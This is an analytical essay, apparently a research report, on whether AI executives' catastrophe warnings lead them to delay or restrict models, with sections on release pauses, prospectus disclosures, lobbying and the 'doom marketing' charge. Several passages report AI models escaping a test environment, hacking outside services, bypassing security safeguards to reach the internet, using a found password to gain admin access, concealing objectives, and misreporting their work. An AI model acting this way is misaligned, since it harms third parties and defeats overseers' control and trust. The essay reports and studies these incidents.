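As AI companies acquired more customers, they looked for ways to respond to a danger without giving up a launch. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protections in its safety policy, including filters for chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. The protections were a real change in how Anthropic deployed its models, though most customers could use Opus 4 much as they had used earlier ones.

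The restriction on Claude Mythos in 2026 cost much more. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described it in October while replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them, through Project Glasswing.

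Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This was one of nine decisions that he said hurt the company commercially while making AI safer. Another was to use biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals mention them in sales pitches. Amodei was defending his company, and he chose the examples and estimated the costs himself. But the Mythos case is easier to check than most, because it involves a particular model and specific dates when access was limited and then opened.

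It also shows how one company holding back a model can help even when competitors will catch up. In October, Constantin notes, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, a competitor came close to matching Anthropic's first Mythos models in only about eight months. For four of those months, defenders could look for weaknesses with a tool that most attackers didn't have. A company that merely stopped training would not have given defenders that head start.

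Mythos's skill at cyberattacks, not a new argument about extinction, prompted Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic had other reasons to be careful. An attack carried out with Mythos would have damaged the company's reputation and possibly led to lawsuits, and some of the victims might have been its own customers. A new and very large model may also be too expensive to offer to everyone at first.

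Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 to limit misuse, according to The Next Web. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor. The removal cut the improvement by about a sixth, but the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the previous one. Intervening during training makes sense because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and a developer can't easily add filters or withdraw access once anyone can download a model.

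### Releases that went ahead

The same companies have also rushed releases. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o, released that May, into one week. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. It launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, and less than a year after Altman signed the statement on extinction.

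The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could explain some of the change, but one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the initial release experimental, but the public could use the model before outside experts could read about its risks. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped safety tests, but it meant that nobody outside the company could object to the results before the release.

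A list of delays alone would make companies look more cautious than they are, because a company has far more reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety than that it considered a delay and went ahead. New models kept appearing even in the fall of 2026, while the chief executives of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

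### The summer of 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. The incident surprised OpenAI officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI described its response on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the runs resume one at a time under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

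OpenAI attributed the slowdown mainly to the incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. Altman told *TIME* that the slowdown wasn't about a single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He said OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than the company expected.

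This looks like a safety policy working as intended, at least in part, because one of its thresholds concerned a danger during development and OpenAI slowed development. The company also accepted a continuing demand on its computing power, estimating that its new monitoring system would use roughly 20% as much as the monitored models use to run. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

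The effect on customers was much smaller. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to a Chinese report, *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). The report also notes that some internet users suspect AI companies could cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. OpenAI had a reason to explain away slow progress, because its investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But that pressure would also have given it a reason to avoid an unnecessary pause.

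Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute recorded 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute therefore helped discover the problem, but Anthropic made the decision to pause.

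Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* for both companies' pauses. An online commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success story for the letter. The timing only partly supports this. OpenAI restricted some research immediately after the incident, and Nolan notes that the wave of incidents prompted the letter. The letter may have encouraged the longer pauses, but the same events could have caused both the letter and the pauses.

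A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the AI labs thought about scaling up models safely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses "a good first step" but said the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

### The model that OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI slowed down again in September, when it paused training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A week later it held back a model it had been about to release.

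OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool in October, but scrapped the release after researchers raised safety concerns during testing, Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would carry on with a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It did worse in both respects than the model it was meant to replace.

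Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while Zeff reports that OpenAI had abandoned the release and would work on making future models safer. Later events support Zeff's account, since OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers therefore waited a month or two longer than planned for a new model.

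OpenAI's decision to hold back this model is the strongest known example of a company withholding a finished product for safety. OpenAI had a launch date, customers who would have wanted the model, and a rival that was earning more. No law is known to have required it to wait. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," which implies that a standard existed and the company followed it.

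Still, an executive who thought talk of extinction was nonsense might have made the same choice. The result came from ordinary testing, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to act on it, because customers don't want a coding assistant that misreports its work or does things they haven't approved. The announcement also came one day before executives were due to meet President Trump, when another embarrassing incident would have been especially unwelcome.

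| Case | Decision | What came just before | Duration | Cost to the company | Other possible reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release smaller versions first | An argument about misuse | Nine months | Small, as it had no products | Publicity |
| First Claude, 2022 | Use it for research, not sales | An argument about racing | Until March 2023 | Probably large in hindsight | Company not ready |
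| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Release with stronger safeguards | The company's own tests | No known delay | Modest | Keeping a published promise |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Limit access to cyber defenders | The model's skill at cyberattacks | About four months | Part of its lead | Liability, cost of running it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Remove cyberattack material from training | Concern about misuse | No known delay | Some hacking ability | Avoiding blame for attacks |
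| OpenAI training, August 2026 | Pause some training | An incident and the company's own tests | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Research delays, extra computing | A weak training run |
| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Pause training of unreleased models | Incidents | Several weeks | Not disclosed | Pressure from staff |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Scrap the release | The company's own tests | A month or two until its successor | Delayed sales | An unreliable product |

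An argument alone was enough to make a company hold a model back in only two cases, the two oldest, when the companies had little or no revenue to lose. Arguments may still have mattered in later cases, because a company is unlikely to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or evade its supervisors unless someone has persuaded it that these dangers are worth looking for. By 2026, arguments may have been working mainly through the tests they had led companies to build.

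### Amodei's account of what changed

Few executives have publicly explained why they changed their minds about slowing down. Amodei did in his September essay, which makes it a valuable first-hand account, though he was also trying to persuade other companies and governments.

Amodei writes that the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense to him because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI, he writes, was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

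On this account, Amodei accepted the warning years before he thought it called for a delay. In 2023 he signed the statement on extinction but still saw no use in a pause. He later changed his mind about how much good a delay would do, and he had two new concerns, that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened at its own company, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

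The sequence of events supports Amodei. The incidents came in July, Anthropic paused some training, and the essay followed in September. Anthropic's decision to hold back a model in 2022 is harder to explain, because AI was less advanced then than in 2023. The two positions can be consistent if Amodei saw a benefit in not provoking a race but none in asking everyone to stop once it had begun. They also match Anthropic's interests. A general pause in 2023 would have made it harder for Anthropic to catch up with OpenAI, but by September 2026 Anthropic was arguably the leader.

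The essay did lead to a change that outsiders can check. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. It has since added evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

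OpenAI's agreements came two months after Amodei urged other companies to take this step, and he may have influenced them. The incidents and the White House Accord had also added pressure to do so. Both arrangements depend on what evaluators can see and publish. An evaluator who thought a model was unsafe would still need the company's executives, or public pressure, to delay its release.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

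On November 30, 2026, Amodei published his second essay on pacing AI development and announced a delay at Anthropic, but news reports disagreed about what was being delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay to training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. Johnson reports that Anthropic had postponed the release of its latest model by six weeks.

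Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions. One was to delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November but postponed it until January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

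The other two decisions concern models that Anthropic had already trained. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. So Ortutay and Eadicicco each describe a real decision, but Johnson attributes the six weeks to the wrong one.

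Delaying pre-training doesn't take anything away from customers now, though it should push back some future release by an amount that nobody outside Anthropic can calculate. The pause in releases and the limit on internal use are changes in deployment, but the essay gives less detail about them. It doesn't name the models or say how long customers had to wait. Anthropic released two models on November 9, so the pause must have started after that date, ended before it, or not covered those models.

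Products already on sale stayed available. Rojas found that Anthropic still listed Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as of December 1, and nothing in the essay suggested that the company would withdraw any of them.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The transfers may matter more than the six-week pause, because those people will still be missing from capabilities work after training resumes.

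Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This is meant to slow the cycle in which each AI system helps build the next. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

### Did a warning cause the delay?

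The November delay is unusual among the recent cases because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He wrote that Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." If that is right, a very large company postponed expensive work because of its assessment of future danger. That makes the delay much more relevant to whether warnings change behavior than a pause that follows a hack.

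We can't tell from the timing which warning, if any, prompted the decision, since Amodei had known the arguments for ten years. The summer's incidents were still recent, even if none directly triggered it. Constantin's report on the delay notes that, weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. That was one of the two developments that Amodei said had changed his mind in September. Most likely, he already believed the general argument and then saw evidence that its conditions were being met at his own company.

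The delay set Anthropic back, though probably by less than six weeks of progress. Amodei calls the setback "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, losing six weeks would halve its lead. But he adds in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues, which will let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. OpenAI had also slowed down in August and September, so Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks relative to its closest rival. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, estimated that OpenAI lost about as much time.

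Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, the company's first major public decision about a model since its stock began trading on November 19. The rise is poor evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because they may have been reacting to rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. One day's opening price also can't show what they would think of a delay that lasted six months.

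A harder objection is that the pause may be partly a matter of scheduling. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would now use its computing power to refine them, as it might have done anyway. The essay doesn't rule this out. A third reader replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. Anthropic is also now a listed company with evaluators inside it, and misleading shareholders about its plans could have legal consequences. These are reasons to believe that Anthropic changed its schedule, but we can't tell from them how much of the change it would have made for other reasons.

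One such reason is the risk of theft. Better protection for model weights makes it less likely that criminals or a hostile government will obtain a dangerous system, and it also protects the company's most valuable asset. Moving engineers to security would be sensible even for a chief executive who cared only about profit. There was plenty of work for them, since Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

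Criticism may also have contributed. Days before the company went public, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day it went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on AI that improves itself. Many of the critics share Anthropic's fears, so if they influenced the decision, warnings of catastrophe would still have played a part, but through concern for the company's reputation rather than its executives' beliefs about the danger.

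It is too early to know whether Anthropic will maintain the delay under pressure. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman responded to the essay the same day by proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz doesn't report that they matched Anthropic's delay. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. An extension would be much stronger evidence than the first six weeks, especially if a competitor had released a better model in the meantime.

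## Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its November delay. Whatever the cause, the rise fits an old suspicion that AI companies profit from describing their products as dangerous. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics call this "doom marketing". If these critics are right, we have little reason to expect a warning to change what a company releases, unless caution also helps sales.

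In the strongest form of the charge, the warnings can be sincere. Executives have many opinions and good reason to repeat the ones that raise money, attract recruits and win over politicians. Sincere warnings could become common in an industry simply because the people who gave them did well. Critics describe three ways a company might benefit.

| Version | How the warning helps the company | What we should see if it is right |
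| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | People infer that a product dangerous enough to end the world must be very powerful | Warnings cluster around launches and fundraising, and come mainly from people with something to sell |
| Capture | Frightened lawmakers pass rules that established companies can afford and their rivals can't | Companies that give warnings lobby for rules that burden others more than themselves |
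| Distraction | Talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing | People who hear the warnings care less about present harms, and companies avoid discussing them |

The evidence best supports the claim that the warnings work as advertising, though it is stronger on what they achieve than on why executives first gave them. The claim that they serve as a distraction has the least support.

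### Do the warnings sell AI?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularized the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but predicts harm instead of benefits. Such criticism gives the company free publicity for capabilities its product may not have. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, but the argument applies even better to executives who issue warnings, because their own companies get the publicity.

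Vinsel's objection is weaker when AI can already do what the warning describes. Since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an executive who warns that AI agents can hack is no longer exaggerating. The objection applies more strongly to warnings that AI could kill everyone, because nobody has seen it come close to doing so.

The timing of some warnings looks suspicious. Bloomberg reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares. Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay "marketing-grade", because Anthropic released an update to Claude the same day. Amodei's September essay appeared while the company was preparing to go public.

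But AI companies launch products so often that a warning on almost any date would look suspiciously timed. Anthropic released models in September, October and November 2026. With one launch a month, evenly spaced, every day falls within about 15 days of a launch, even without counting minor updates like the one Quartz noticed. Companies also don't always choose when they give warnings. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could help people create biological weapons within two to three years, a warning listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). He testified in July, the month Anthropic released Claude 2, but a Senate subcommittee had set the date of the hearing.

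To test the claim properly, someone would have to list every warning, launch and funding round, then check whether the warnings fall closer to the launches and funding rounds than they would if the warnings' dates were shuffled. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The warnings also predate the products. Legg was discussing the dangers in 2011, and Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence months before OpenAI was founded. People with no AI model to sell, including Hinton and Yudkowsky, give the same warnings. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to have been meant as marketing for Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

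So advertising is a poor explanation of where the warnings came from, but better evidence suggests that they help Anthropic now. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways the company's main selling point, and notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety. Coxon himself had joined the company for its safety reputation, according to the news site The State of AI.

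In these cases, Anthropic is mostly selling reassurance. The more frightening a technology seems, the more valuable a careful supplier becomes. Critics accuse Anthropic both of this and of using danger to advertise its technology's power. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting this to investors as a core advantage.

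A reputation for caution can also drive customers away. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the continuing dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons aren't mainly about extinction, but they are hard to explain as a way to sell more AI.

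### What Anthropic told investors

An executive can exaggerate in an essay at little legal risk. A company selling shares has to be more careful, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in its prospectus, the document that describes the business and its risks. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026.

In it, Anthropic said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization." It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Because those models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine both. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

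The State of AI argues that these statements mean more than earlier ones because a prospectus is a legal account of what management believes could go wrong. Talking about extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic and had helped it stand out.

That is a good reason to distrust a prospectus that omits a danger, but a weaker reason to believe one that warns of it. Investors sue when a company hides a danger that later costs them money, but they have much less reason to sue over a disclosed danger that never materializes, so lawyers tend to list everything they can think of. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400, although quantum computers are widely considered much less likely than AI to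 end humanity.

The law doesn't force every AI company to write as much about risk as Anthropic did. Ortutay notes that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's managers and lawyers considered catastrophe serious enough to disclose, but the prospectus doesn't show how likely they think it is.

Specific disclosures are more informative than general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors could test these claims in court, unlike a claim about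 human extinction.

Anthropic's IPO filing mostly described catastrophe as something that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The omission isn't surprising, because securities law exists to protect investors. But disclosing a danger to either audience doesn't oblige a company to reduce it. Anthropic could, for example, warn that its models might improve faster than its safety measures and then keep improving the models just as fast.

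### What AI companies have lobbied for

An industry captures a regulator when it gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. An established company may welcome an expensive rule if its competitors are less able to afford it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering", and he repeated the charge of capture about Amodei's November 2026 plan.

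In early December, Amodei described some of his lobbying in a long post, which the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). In 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Amodei wrote that every large AI company hated the bill and that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor.

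The amendments Anthropic wanted would have weakened the bill, partly by limiting the state's power to penalize companies before a catastrophe happened. Amodei could reply that a weaker law was better than none. After the legislature adopted some of the changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

Amodei wrote that after SB 53 became law, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and helped pass one in Illinois that he considers the strongest in the country. These efforts don't fit the regulatory capture theory well. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, not to start-ups.

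Other people in the industry have spent heavily to prevent regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political group that launched with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First, a group backed by Anthropic, has supported candidates who favor AI safety laws. Brockman had warned in 2018 that it wouldn't matter who won the race if everyone died, but he later helped pay for a campaign against regulation. He withdrew a $25 million donation in 2026 after OpenAI employees objected. If executives gave warnings mainly to obtain rules that protect their companies, Brockman's funding of that campaign would have undermined his own goal.

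The best evidence for capture is a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to some congressional offices and Politico published in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

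Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override some state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators and would never have let the Commerce Department set any. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court. The draft told the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on security and on AI that automates AI research.

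Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. The company's explanations are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson told Politico that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." By December Amodei was saying that the text wasn't even a first draft of a real bill, that its provision overriding state laws was too broad, and that he had never read it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, took a position in between, calling the text a translation of the company's ideas into legislative language that left out some of what the company wanted, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

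The draft looks more like self-protection than an attempt to shut out rivals, since OpenAI and Google would have benefited from the same limits on government power. It is still hard to reconcile with Amodei's warnings, because someone who thinks AI could soon take over the internet should want a government that can act quickly.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fits the exclusion theory better. In July 2026 Nvidia organized a letter opposing limits on these models. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic didn't (Masnick, 2026). Writing on Techdirt, Masnick argues that Anthropic wants to forbid everything that makes open models good, although it says it opposes a ban. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if free alternatives got worse. It also has a safety reason for its position, because a developer can't take back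 a model that people have downloaded. Nvidia has a financial interest too, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

Karpf's version of the argument doesn't depend on bad motives. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but he objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation, and he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For example, requiring every company to admit embedded evaluators would change little for Anthropic, which already has them. But a sincere company would also adopt a practice before asking others to, so we can't infer the motive from this pattern.

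Karpf's practical objection is more persuasive. Supervisors can work inside banks because governments put them there and back them with the threat of large fines. He expects AI evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Either the AI industry will pay them well and they will depend on it, or they will earn far less than the staff they check and eventually apply for jobs at the same companies.

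In November Amodei partly met this objection by asking for legislation. But the October draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, a policy researcher at LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which is much the same problem. Anthropic hasn't captured Congress so far, either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside the company.

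### Do the warnings hide present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made the best-known case for the distraction version in March 2023, in reply to the open letter calling for a pause. They argued that the letter focused on imagined future systems and ignored the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and flooding the world with synthetic media. On this view, companies prefer talking about a rogue superintelligence to talking about how they treat workers.

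Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms, in survey experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout.

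Companies' documents don't fit the theory either. Saeri and colleagues found that developers of general-purpose AI were far more likely to acknowledge discrimination as a risk than misalignment. Anthropic's prospectus covers misinformation, surveillance and opposition to data centers as well as the end of humanity. Officials have also kept pursuing ordinary harms. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and even Anthropic's draft bill left state child-safety laws in place.

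A weaker claim may still be true, which is that the warnings take legislators' time away from the harms AI already causes. That time is limited, and a bill about dangers that could kill more than 50 people does nothing for someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm. An experiment with headlines can't show how Congress would otherwise have spent its time.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

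*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signers disagree about almost everything else. They include Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI pioneer Judea Pearl also signed. Their agreement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one faction, but not that its warnings are false, since many signers give the same warnings.

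Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but its chief science officer explained the change to *TIME*, so the company didn't do it quietly. The leaked draft supports the lobbying charge much more strongly than the company's work on state laws does. Some signers also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit Anthropic's warnings, it would also discredit these signers' criticism.

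It's unclear whether Anthropic replied to the statement directly, but Amodei's essay twelve days later defended the strategy that the signers attack.

### A warning can be both sincere and useful

AI executives can believe a warning that also helps their companies, just as a vaccine maker can profit from warning about a disease its scientists fear. Evidence of a commercial benefit therefore doesn't establish the executives' motives, but it does make the warning weaker evidence of what they believe.

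Suppose 50 of 100 executives sincerely fear a catastrophe and 50 don't. If giving a warning is good for business, perhaps 45 of the worried executives will give one, along with 40 of the others. The chance that a warning from one of these executives is sincere is then 45 in 85, or 53%, barely above half. If giving a warning is bad for business, perhaps only 30 of the worried executives and 5 of the others will give one, and the chance of sincerity is 30 in 35, or 86%.

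Altman's private emails from 2015 are better evidence of his beliefs than anything he signed after OpenAI had products. But even the 30 executives who gave a sincere warning against their own interests might not have delayed or restricted anything. The State of AI reports that Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."
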